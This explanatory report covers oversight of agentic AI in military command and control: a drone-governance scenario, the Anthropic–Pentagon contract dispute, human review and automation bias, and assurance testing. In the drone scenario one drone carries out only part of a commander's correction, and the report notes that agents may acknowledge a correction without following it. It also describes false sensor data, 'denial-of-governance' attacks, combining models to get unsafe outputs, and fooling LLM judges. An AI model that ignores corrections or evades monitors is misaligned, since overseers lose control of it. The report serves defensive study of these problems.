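Sahoo demonstrates the framework with a scenario in which eight surveillance drones watch a contested river crossing.

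| Minute | Event | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The mission begins | 0.92 | Normal |
| 23 | An adversary feeds in false sensor data that suggests a valuable target, and three drones accept it | 0.64 | Elevated monitoring |
| 28 | The commander tells the drones to disregard the target, but one moves only 40% of its sensor time away from it | 0.58 | Restricted autonomy |
| 33 | The commander resets that drone's assessments, and the system flags the false source for all the drones | 0.71 | Elevated monitoring |
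| 45 | A scheduled check confirms that the drones have recovered | 0.86 | Normal |

Because the score fell below 0.6, the rules require a review after the mission. The review traces the problem to the false sensor data and recommends stricter certification for drones of that type.

The scenario shows how the parts are supposed to fit together, but it is not evidence that they work. Sahoo invented the events and numbers, and some of the numbers are inconsistent.

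The most important inconsistency concerns the correction at minute 28. The framework's measure is the share of a correction that the drone carried out, divided by a target share. At minutes 0 and 33, the measures equal the shares (0.92 and 0.88), so the target must be 1.0. At minute 28, a share of 0.40 gives a measure of 0.67, which requires a target of 0.6. Sahoo may have used the lower target that the framework sets for moderate corrections, but the paper does not explain the change.

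With a target of 1.0, the correction measure and the overall score would both be 0.40. The level would still be restricted autonomy, but on the edge of minimal autonomy. The choice of target also determines whether the commander gets a warning. The correction alert comes on below 0.6, so a measure of 0.67 would not trigger it, even though the drone had ignored more than half of the order.

Two other measures do not match their definitions. At minute 28, the share of drones following orders is given as 1.0, but one of the eight is not following orders, so it should be 0.875. At minute 33, the share of the budget remaining is 0.71, so the overall score cannot rise to 0.86 at minute 45 unless the commander adds to the budget, which the scenario does not mention. These errors would be easy to fix, but they show that a single score can look precise when its inputs are wrong.

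A more basic difficulty is that the score measures control, not accuracy. Suppose the commander in the strait believes a fishing boat is a missile boat, and the agent correctly disagrees. Their disagreement lowers the score. If the commander overrides the agent, the framework requires the agent to defer unless a built-in safety rule prevents this. A reset could then erase the agent's correct assessment.

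Adversaries could also attack the framework itself, which Sahoo calls "denial-of-governance". They might feed in strange data to lower the score until the drones could do very little. Sahoo suggests keeping the thresholds secret and varying them at random, though this could make the drones less predictable for their own commander. The paper also acknowledges that the measures still need calibrating against real agents and that operators may have too much to monitor.

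### Limits set by contract

A supplier can also limit a pipeline through its contract. In 2026, such limits led to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over who should decide what military AI may do. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused to accept that language.

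In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive argued that current AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and wrote that the two exceptions had not held back the use of Claude. Anthropic later stated that the exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions.

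The Pentagon held that a supplier should not set the terms for military operations. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the request would prevent Anthropic from jeopardising critical operations, according to Common Dreams. Parnell also said the department did not want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. The two sides therefore disagreed more about whether a company could prohibit these uses than about the uses themselves.

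On 3 March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), his department's reasons included Anthropic's ability to change the model and its safeguards. Officials also said that an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation made them doubt that the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding and said it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'".

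The courts have disagreed. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation under a different law and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the risk that a heavily constrained model could shut down during an operation. The dissenting judge argued that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted in November that the court would probably agree to do so.

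A contract is a weaker limit on a pipeline than a restriction built into its software. A clause against autonomous weapons would forbid the headquarters from letting step 20 send a firing order straight to the patrol boat, but it would not block the order. The supplier might not find out, especially on a classified network. The same clause would allow the pipeline to recommend targets to an officer, so it would not address most errors in the advice a commander receives.

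A supplier can also train its model to refuse certain requests. The appeals court noted that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the department cannot keep using old versions indefinitely. Because a trained refusal is a limit inside the model, it may fail when needed or block a legitimate request. The Pentagon has good reason to want predictable software in a crisis, but removing the supplier's limits does not make the model more reliable. If the armed forces want sole control of the limits, they have to build and enforce their own.

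### What tight limits cost

Every limit takes away some of the speed or flexibility that made agents attractive. If the naval pipeline produces its options in ten seconds but must wait two minutes for an officer at each of three points, it takes 6 minutes 10 seconds, or 37 times as long. That is still about half the 12 minutes a human staff might need. With six such waits, the pipeline would be slightly slower than the staff.

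The loss of flexibility is harder to measure. An agent might find a coastguard camera with a clear view of the unidentified vessel's deck. If the camera is not on the list of permitted tools, the agent cannot use it, and the commander may never learn that the deck holds fishing nets instead of a gun. If designers fix every step and tool in advance, they might as well use a conventional program for much of the work, since it would be cheaper and more predictable.

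The benefits and risks of giving an agent more freedom differ from step to step. Letting it search more databases gives it more chances to find contrary evidence, although an attacker could exploit each outside source. Letting it send more kinds of order to an armed boat mainly increases the harm a mistake can do. A sensible design would therefore give agents more freedom to search and draft than to transmit or fire.

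The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend widening an agent's permissions as evidence builds up and narrowing them again after failures. This advice is hard to follow under the Pentagon's 30-day deadline for adopting new models. A headquarters that had spent six months learning how much freedom it could safely give one model would have much less evidence about its replacement.

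## Where humans check the pipeline and how well they do it

Software limits can keep a patrol boat inside a marked area, but armed forces rely on people to catch mistakes the limits cannot, such as misjudging whether another vessel has a gun on deck. How many they catch depends on what they can see, how much time they have and how many outputs they have already approved that shift.

### Approval, supervision and limits set in advance

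A human is "in the loop" if the pipeline waits for their approval before taking an action. A human is "on the loop" if the pipeline acts by itself while they watch and can stop it. A commander can also set limits before the mission and let the pipeline work within them, without anyone monitoring each action.

These arrangements differ most when nobody responds. Suppose the patrol boat is about to fire a warning shot and the watch officer is on the telephone. A boat that needs approval waits, while a boat under supervision fires unless the officer stops it in time. A boat with only advance limits fires if those limits allow warning shots, even if the situation has changed since the commander set them. An adversary who jams the radio would therefore stop a boat that needs approval from firing, but could remove the only check on a boat under supervision.

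Supervision suits defence against incoming missiles, where waiting for approval could mean losing the ship. It also lets one officer oversee several boats. But the power to stop an action is of little use if the action is over before the officer understands it. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, an essay from a Canadian peace institute, asks whether control is meaningful when a person supervises a drone fleet but cannot intervene in real time.

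### Where to put the checks

Suppose the naval pipeline controls the boat and runs 24 times in an eight-hour watch. In six of those runs, it directs the boat to take two actions that are hard to undo, such as aiming a targeting radar and firing a warning shot. The officer needs one minute to check a step and five minutes to check a whole order or one of these hard-to-undo actions.

| Placement | Checks per watch | Officer's time | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
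|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 480 | 8 hours | A wrong identity at step 8, before later agents use it | Contradictions between distant steps, and more of everything as the officer tires |
| Before irreversible actions | 12 | 1 hour | A false threat, before the boat acts on it | A real threat that the pipeline overlooked, because "keep watching" needs no approval |
| Only at the end | 24 | 2 hours | An order that is inconsistent or out of proportion | An early error that all the later steps repeat |

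Checking every step would fill the officer's watch and might not make the orders any more reliable. If each step is wrong 1% of the time and the officer repairs 70% of the errors, each step ends up right 99.7% of the time, but a chain of 20 steps is still wrong 5.8% of the time. A single check at the end that catches 70% of wrong orders lets a wrong order through in about 5% of runs. Step-by-step checks save runs that a final check would only reject, but they make the orders more reliable only if the officer catches a larger share of errors that way. An officer who makes 480 decisions in a night will probably catch a smaller share.

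Checks before irreversible actions use the officer's time best, but they would not expose the false shipping notice that described a hostile patrol craft as a fishing boat. The pipeline would recommend watching the vessel, so there would be no irreversible action for anyone to approve. The headquarters could address this by adding one short check of the vessel's identity after step 8. That would bring the total to 36 checks and 84 minutes a watch, still less than checking every final order.

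### What a final check lets through

A 20-step chain with a 1% error rate per step gets about 180 of every 1,000 orders wrong. A reviewer who catches 70% of the wrong orders stops 126 and misses 54, or about 5% of all orders.

This assumes that the officer can see the errors. If the screen shows only the pipeline's summary, the officer may notice that an order contradicts itself, but not that the agent at step 4 reported a deck gun that doesn't exist. Suppose only one error in five shows up in the summary. The officer then catches 25 of the 36 visible errors, and 155 of the original 180 get through.

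The share of all orders that are wrong and get past the check is e(1 − vc), where e is the share of orders that are wrong, v is the share of errors visible to the reviewer, and c is the share of visible errors that the reviewer catches. If e is 0.18 and v is 0.2, a reviewer who catches every visible error still lets through wrong orders equal to 14.4% of all orders. Making more errors visible on the screen therefore helps more than making the officer more careful. Multiple layers of review have the same weakness when they all rely on one record, as officials' accounts of the Minab strike suggest.

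### Whether officers trust machines too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good output because a machine produced it.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) is the most direct test on future officers. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After answering, they received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

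In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials where the advice was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjustment for differences such as age and sex.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion is much more common than automation bias. The 45% is probably too high, because they seem to have counted cadets who were right from the start and kept their answer as rejecting correct advice. They counted participants as following advice only if they switched their answer, and their 516 cadet trials almost exactly match the number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44% ≈ 519), which suggests that they included trials in which the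 cadet already agreed with the AI.

The cadets may also have looked more independent than a watch officer would be because they committed to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas an officer at the end of a pipeline usually sees the recommendation first. Cadets are less experienced than the officers who would handle a crisis, and sorting ten pictures is very different from making decisions in one. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. Its results suggested that a little knowledge of AI can make people more likely to over-rely on it, while people who know a lot are better at judging when to trust it.

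For a larger experiment, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 serving members of the Israeli military. The abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from AI, but that more detailed information removed the difference. He found no automation bias but calls the experiment a single study with clear limitations.

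An officer can be cautious about AI recommendations without being able to tell which ones are bad. An officer who distrusts them all equally will reject good ones along with bad ones. Detailed information that makes people more willing to approve a strike improves their decisions only if it is true.

### How often users approve what agents do

Civilian programmers have far more practice than military officers at approving agents' actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most commands are safe, so that figure alone does not prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests that people examine a few substantial decisions more carefully than many small ones.

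Anthropic also tested attention directly. A research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. If a watch officer caught errors at the testers' overall rate, about 156 of the 180 wrong orders would get through instead of 54.

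The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less at stake than an officer whose decision might kill someone. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, since it was replacing these requests with an automatic reviewer. Still, the decline within a session should concern any headquarters that plans to ask for hundreds of approvals a night.

Reviewers also seem to relax over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents, made by 400 repeat reviewers over seven months. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in reviewers' earliest reviews to 42.4% in their latest, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people in the same projects declined, so a general increase in leniency does not explain the change. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra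 trust, but the study did not directly measure the code's quality.

Uninformative approval requests make the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with how agents handled files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent acted under automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command without making clear what it would do. An officer asked to approve "execute option 2" would similarly not be told clearly what the action would do.

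### Patriot in 2003 and the reports from Gaza

Two cases from the 2003 invasion of Iraq show what can happen when people have little time to review a system's output. On 23 March, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both airmen. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A British inquiry found that their training had concentrated on recognising threats, not on identifying false alarms. On 2 April, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

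The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that its crews had been trained to trust the software. The operators had authority to hold fire, but little time and no easy way to check the classification. A watch officer with an unreliable track faces the same problem, although Patriot was not a chain of language models.

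In the first week of April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published an account of Lavender, a program that recommended people as targets in Gaza (Sharma, 2024, *Human-in-the-loop Dilemmas*). A passage from *Black Box Warfare*, quoted by a reader on Schneier on Security, summarises such reports as saying that Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets early in the campaign and that many operators approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. At that speed, one person could approve all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks.

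The Israeli military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. An article in JUSTICE, a journal of Jewish lawyers and jurists, likewise describes it as a basic principle of the Israeli military that only a commander can make the final decision to use force. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, think the accounts of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. In their view, Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept.

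Neither a rule requiring independent examination nor anonymous accounts can establish how long officers typically spent examining a recommendation. The experiment on Israeli personnel leaves actual practice uncertain too, because people who are cautious in a study may behave differently after approving targets for weeks. Records of when each officer opened and approved a recommendation would help resolve this uncertainty.

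### What a supervisor needs

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) draws on research into human supervision of machines to set out what an operator needs to oversee a system. It argues that without these conditions, keeping a person nominally in the loop is not oversight.

| Condition | What it means for the watch officer | How the pipeline can undermine it |
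|---|---|---|
| An accurate picture of the system | Knows what the pipeline is doing, what it will probably do next and where it is unreliable | A new model behaves differently from the one the officer learned |
| Awareness of the situation | Knows what is happening in the strait, not just on the screen | The officer's only view of the strait comes from the pipeline |
| Authority | Can reject an order or stop the boat without asking permission | Commanders treat every delay as a failure |
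| Time | Can understand the problem and act before any harm occurs | The pipeline produces orders faster than anyone can read them |
| A manageable load | Has few enough decisions to give each one proper attention | One officer supervises several pipelines |

Improving the pipeline can weaken these conditions. An officer who has watched a pipeline work correctly for a month has had little practice taking over from it. According to research cited by Richard and colleagues, more automation usually improves routine performance and often reduces workload, but it leaves people less aware of the situation and slower to recover when the automation fails.

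In their example of a rubber stamp, a system keeps recommending new tasks for military units as the units finish jobs, suffer losses or become available. The system's output, not the number of staff, determines how many recommendations each officer must review. An officer has six minutes for each recommendation at 10 an hour, but only 30 seconds at 120 an hour during heavy fighting, when a mistake could do the most harm.

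The approval rate can rise because the system has become more reliable or because officers have stopped reading its recommendations, so a rising rate alone does not show whether anything has gone wrong. Once officers approve almost everything, the system is in effect making the decisions, although a person is still responsible for them on the command chart. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend recording how often officers reject recommendations and why. The headquarters also needs to confirm that each rejection takes effect, because an agent may acknowledge a correction without following it.

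Richard and colleagues leave to future research how to measure whether a system meets these conditions, because this requires experiments with human operators and a stable system for them to supervise.

### The US argument over targeting speed

Americans argued for much of 2026 about whether people can still judge targets properly at the speed AI allows. The case for speed begins with results. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. Kane and Chaudhry report that strikes at the start of the 2026 Iran campaign came at more than twice the pace of those in the 2003 invasion. Speed can also matter because a mobile missile launcher may fire or move away while staff are still discussing it.

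*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports tighter rules, warns that AI models are unpredictable in unfamiliar conditions but acknowledges a serious case for autonomy in data processing, targeting and decision support. The US government opposes fixed standards for human involvement. At talks on autonomous weapons in March, its delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. The delegation argued that existing law does not require a stricter standard and that such a standard could restrict legitimate weapons.

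Critics reply that speed changes the judgement itself. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) imagines aircraft with minutes of fuel left and an AI that highlights a single building, reducing many possible answers to one. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Kane and Chaudhry support faster adoption, but they too warn that fluent recommendations with precise coordinates encourage people to defer too much.

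The critics also want firmer rules. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) said in March that the Pentagon's January strategy had apparently removed the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), sent to Congress in June, still treated that requirement as department policy but noted that no federal law clearly prevents AI weapons from killing without real human control.

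Shereshevsky warns that AI targeting could allow much more destruction without any violation of the law. The law of war permits attacks on military targets but does not require them, and armed forces have often held back partly because they could find only so many targets. AI could remove that limit. In his illustration, a human process might identify 100 targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day. One remedy he discusses is to presume that an AI-assisted strike is illegal if expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold.

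Much of the dispute is about how armed forces use the time they save. At the Iran campaign's average of about 340 targets a day, a 15-minute review of each would take 85 hours, or about 11 officers on eight-hour shifts, which a major command could staff. At 5,000 targets a day, a peak that Kane and Chaudhry attribute to a book on Project Maven, the same review would need about 156 officers. Armed forces can therefore generate targets quickly and carefully review those that will still be there in an hour, provided that the headquarters keeps enough reviewers, but agent staffs are also supposed to make headquarters smaller.

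### Making approval more than a signature

The simplest improvement is to show reviewers independent evidence alongside the recommendation. The officer deciding whether to intercept the vessel should see the satellite image itself as well as the description from step 4, and any report that contradicts the pipeline's conclusion. Agents in failed runs often had such evidence and ignored it. An explanation written by the pipeline is a poor substitute because it can repeat the original mistake. Richard and colleagues cite research showing that explanations sometimes increase over-reliance, especially when they are hard to follow or merely make an answer sound plausible.

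The order in which the screen presents decisions also matters. A prototype in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) links a proposed action to the earlier ones and to their combined consequences. An officer asked to approve the use of a targeting radar would see that the boat had already moved 2 km closer to the other vessel, whose crew might see the two actions together as preparation for an attack.

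Forced alternatives make the officer consider more than one answer. The screen could hide the recommendation until the officer had identified the vessel from the raw evidence, much as the West Point experiment did. It could also show two explanations for the turn, such as an attack and a fishing boat returning to its nets, and require the officer to say which observation would tell them apart. This takes time, and an invented alternative can be as misleading as an invented gun, so the method makes most sense for a few serious decisions.

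Planted test errors measure whether reviewers are paying attention. Airports do this by adding false images of weapons to luggage scans. A headquarters could insert a known mistake into the officer's queue and use software to stop the false order from leaving the building. It would need many such tests to estimate the officer's catch rate well. If an officer catches 7 of 10 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 35% to 93%. After 70 catches in 100, the range narrows to about 60% to 79%. Planted errors also need to resemble real ones, since catching a misspelt ship's name shows little about whether the officer would notice a mistaken identity.

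A time floor keeps the approval button inactive for a set time, such as two minutes. It prevents 20-second approvals but doesn't ensure that the reviewer reads anything. In Yu and colleagues' data, the typical wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because code spent longer in the queue, while comments declined. A time floor would also have to be waived for a ship under attack, and the Patriot crews believed they were under attack too. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else inspect long runs of approvals, neither of which delays an urgent order.

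### Second reviewers and shared blind spots

Adding a second reviewer helps much less when both reviewers read the same summary. If two officers each catch 70% of errors independently, they miss only 9% together, and about 16 of the 180 wrong orders get through, compared with 54 for one officer. But if both read the same summary, in which only one error in five is visible, 147 get through, just 8 fewer than with one officer. The second officer may also check less carefully because a colleague has already signed.

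In Anthropic's experiment, its automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, compared with 13.6% for people, and did equally well late in a session. People caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed (5%), but 15% of those it blocked. Although the numbers are small, they suggest that the commands the machine missed were also harder for people to recognise. Requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

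A military order may be harder for a machine to review than a computer command. A reviewer can tell from the text of a command that it would delete a company's data, but can't tell from an order to intercept a missile boat whether the boat exists. A reviewer running on the same model as the other agents may also miss the same errors they do. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems. In the strait, the most useful second reviewer might be the crew of a patrol aircraft, who can look at the vessel's deck without having read the pipeline's assessment.

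## Testing a pipeline before and after it is fielded

Software limits and human reviewers protect a headquarters only if they work in the pipeline it runs. Testers can measure whether they do, but each test uses one version of the pipeline, one set of tools and one set of situations. Somebody then has to judge whether the result will hold on a real night in the strait, when the traffic is different and an adversary is trying to deceive the agents.

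### What an assurance case contains

Engineers set out that judgement in an assurance case, which has three parts. The claims are what must be true for the system to be acceptable. The evidence is what testers observed. The argument is the reasoning for why those observations support the claims about the system in service.

Suppose the navy claims that the agent at step 8 identifies at least 99% of vessels correctly, and cites as evidence a test in which the agent got 998 of 1,000 right. The navy then has to argue that the test vessels resemble those in the strait and that the test reports resemble those that step 7 produces. If the testers wrote the reports themselves, but another agent writes them in service, that argument may fail even though the claim is clear and the evidence is genuine.

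Richard and colleagues think the weak part of an assurance case for agents is the argument linking the evidence to the claims. A programme can complete every required test without giving a commander good reason to expect the agents to behave the same way in service.

Richard and colleagues screened 26 documents on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems and extracted 240 testing practices. They also held about a dozen expert interviews for context. They then compared the practices with seven properties of agents: lasting memory, flexible objectives, a growing set of connections, open-ended actions, freedom to seek out information, variation that builds up from step to step, and delegation to other agents. They conclude that agents weaken all eight assumptions on which the practices rest. One assumption is that a person can supervise the system, and the other seven concern the system itself.

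The study's conclusion comes from reasoning, not experiments. The study uses only public documents, mostly from the United States, the United Kingdom and NATO, so classified programmes may already have answers to some of the problems, and test teams may have useful habits that no document describes. The study therefore identifies gaps in published methods but cannot establish that any particular pipeline is unsafe.

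### Behaviour and inputs that testers cannot list

Testers can't try every situation, so they sort situations into classes that they expect the system to treat alike, and test a few from each. In one of Richard and colleagues' examples, a system that allocates forces proposes two moves. One transfers a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the unit screening the main force, an hour before the main force goes into action. Both count as "reassign a unit", so a tester who samples that class might check only the harmless one.

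Testers also normally control a system's inputs, but an agent may choose its own sources. Suppose the navy compares the pipeline's performance on clear and foggy nights, and the agent at step 10 searches an older database on the foggy ones. If the pipeline makes more errors in fog, the testers cannot easily tell whether the fog or the database caused them.

Connection tests cover a fixed list of databases, tools and partner systems. When an ally's system joins a coalition network, the list goes out of date, and so does any certificate based on it. The ally also brings its own rules of engagement and chain of authority, so the new connection can change who is accountable for a decision.

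### Results that vary and evidence that ages

Repeated trials are most useful when each one is an independent sample of the same behaviour. In one scenario, two staffs give a planning system the same problem and receive different plans, although neither staff has made a mistake. Each step builds on the one before, so a small early difference can grow. Both plans may be sound, but testing one shows little about the range of plans the system might produce. Richard and colleagues cite a study of ten recent designs for coordinating agents. For seven of them, the reported effect was smaller than the normal variation between runs.

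Armed forces usually retest a system after its software changes, but an agent with lasting memory can start to behave differently without an update. For example, a system might maintain a picture of activity at sea across changes of watch and give each new officer its inferences alongside the sensor observations, without marking which is which. If the system guessed that a vessel was fishing from the way it turned, the officer may see only "fishing boat". That guess also influences the system's later behaviour. The version number stays the same, so nothing prompts a new test. Wiping the memory at every change of watch would restore the tested condition, but it would also remove the continuity the system is supposed to provide.

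A system's objectives can also shift. It should reorder its priorities when new intelligence arrives, but it might also reorder them because it has misread the commander's intent, and the resulting list can be the same in both cases. Researchers have proposed measures of "goal drift", but none is yet a standard.

### Parts that pass and a whole that fails

Engineers usually test components first and then the assembled system, assuming that a component will behave much the same once installed. Richard and colleagues describe a planning system whose orchestrator assigns supply, strikes and intelligence collection to three sub-agents. Each returns a valid plan, but the three plans assume different timetables and positions for the same forces. The conflict arises only when the orchestrator combines the plans, so no test of a single sub-agent could find it. In a human staff, the officers responsible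 might have noticed it while talking to one another.

The same problem affects security. In an experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. This shows that safe components do not guarantee a safe system, but the attacker chose how to combine the models, so the 43% figure does not predict what would happen in a military pipeline.

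Testers can look for such failures by planting known errors where one agent hands work to another. In the naval pipeline, they could change "fishing boat" to "missile boat" in the message from step 8 and record whether any later step flags the error. They could run the same test on a human staff for comparison.

### Narrower claims that tests could support

Richard and colleagues find that published methods cannot support a broad claim such as "the pipeline is reliable". They think narrower claims could be supported if the methods for testing them mature.

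| Claim | How testers could support it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The pipeline works within a bounded mission envelope, meaning a stated role and set of conditions | Sample scenarios from across the envelope, as developers of driverless cars do | A contested strait is harder to define than a type of road, and an adversary can look for conditions outside the envelope |
| The whole path is correct | Check tool calls and intermediate conclusions as well as the final order | Reviewing every step takes a long time |
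| Software enforces the limits | Try to make the agents break each limit and confirm that the software blocks them | Engineers can enforce only rules that they can state precisely |
| Variation between runs stays within a stated range | Repeat a scenario from the same starting state and record the spread of results | A good average can hide rare, severe failures |

Judging each step as well as the final answer matters because an agent can reach an acceptable answer in an unacceptable way. For example, the pipeline might recommend watching a vessel only because two errors cancelled out. Richard and colleagues report serious problems with using another language model as a judge to review the logs. Rewording the judge's marking instructions can change its verdict even if the meaning stays the same. In one study, changing an agent's written reasoning, but none of its actions, raised the judge's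 false-positive rate by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues recommend using model judges to find runs that deserve a closer look, not to certify a system.

### How many clean trials it takes

Suppose the navy claims that the pipeline correctly handles at least 99% of encounters with civilian vessels at night, with radar and one camera working and no more than 30 vessels in the strait. It handles an encounter correctly if it doesn't recommend force and no step classifies the vessel as hostile without support from an independent sensor.

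By the product rule, a pipeline with reliability r completes n independent trials without a failure with probability rⁿ. If its true reliability is 99% or lower, that probability is at most 0.99ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the navy needs enough trials to make this chance no more than 5%:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The navy therefore needs 299 trials with no failures, or 473 trials if it allows one failure. To support a claim of 99.9% reliability, it needs 2,995 trials with no failures.

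A pipeline has to be much better than 99% reliable to have a good chance of passing a test of 299 trials without an error. One that is right in 99.5% of trials would have only a 22% chance of passing, and one that is right in 99.9% would have a 74% chance.

Even a 99% success rate may not be good enough. The naval pipeline runs 24 times in an eight-hour watch, or 72 times a day. If every run involved a civilian vessel, a 1% failure rate would produce about five failures a week. A limit or a human reviewer would then have to stop each one.

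The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the testers write 30 scenarios and make ten small variations of each. If the ten variations of a scenario always succeed or fail together, the 300 trials contain only as much information as 30, and 30 trials without a failure support a reliability of only about 90%.

Partial dependence has a smaller effect. A rule of thumb from survey statistics estimates the effective number of trials as n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ], where n is the total number of trials, m is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With 300 trials in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is about 55. Fifty-five independent trials without a failure support a reliability of about 95%.

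Memory can also make trials dependent on each other, because an agent may carry information from one trial into the next. Testers can reset the memory before each trial, but then they are testing a pipeline with no history. A better method is to start each trial from a different snapshot of the memory saved during real operations.

The argument in this assurance case must also cover how the testers chose their scenarios. A random sample of recorded traffic may represent ordinary nights well, but it can't represent a vessel whose crew is trying to fool the pipeline. The navy would need a separate claim about deliberate deception, supported by test attacks on the whole pipeline.

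### Fielding in stages and watching for drift

Some evidence can come only from real use. In staged fielding, an armed force gives a system more responsibility as evidence builds up. The naval pipeline could start in "shadow" mode, receiving live reports while the human staff does the work and nobody acts on the pipeline's output. It could then advise a commander, and later draft orders for a watch officer to check. If the navy ever let it control a boat, the first boat could be unarmed.

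Shadow mode would produce 299 runs in just over four days. These runs would be a poor substitute for 299 independent trials, because the same ferries and fishing boats cross the strait every night, but they would still reveal problems that the test scenarios missed, such as a local radar fault or an unfamiliar type of boat.

Monitoring software can check for drift, a change in a system's behaviour over time, by tracking measures such as the share of vessels that the pipeline labels hostile. If this share rises from 2% during testing to 5% afterwards, the strait may have become more dangerous, or the pipeline may have changed.

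Richard and colleagues describe a method that could help to tell these apart. Engineers keep a frozen copy of the system, including its memory, as it was when it passed its tests, and periodically run it on a sample of live reports. If the frozen copy also labels 5% of vessels hostile, the traffic has probably changed. If it labels only 2% hostile, something in the live pipeline is probably responsible. Engineers could then alter individual memories in a test copy to find which one caused the change.

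A fixed reference is useful because monitors that constantly update their baseline can miss a slow decline in performance. If the share of hostile labels rises a little each week, the baseline may rise with it, leaving the change undetected.

Correcting drift can be difficult too. If an officer tells the pipeline that a vessel is a fishing boat, the correction must also reach every summary, sub-agent and draft order that relied on the old identity. According to Richard and colleagues, current agent systems often have trouble passing corrections on, and harm can occur before the last copy is corrected.

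### Expiry dates on test evidence

Richard and colleagues recommend setting conditions under which test evidence expires and naming who is responsible for the remaining uncertainty. For the naval pipeline, the evidence might expire after 90 days, or sooner if engineers change the model, add an agent or connect a new database, or if the monitor detects unusual behaviour. The headquarters would also need a rule for what to do when the evidence expires, such as returning the pipeline to shadow mode until it passes testing again.

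Repeating every test after every small change would be wasteful. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration has published guidance on change control plans, which let regulators authorise a limited range of future changes in advance. A navy could similarly approve minor changes to the wording of an agent's instructions in advance, provided that the pipeline passed a standard set of tests after each change. Switching to a new model would fall outside the plan and need a fuller review.

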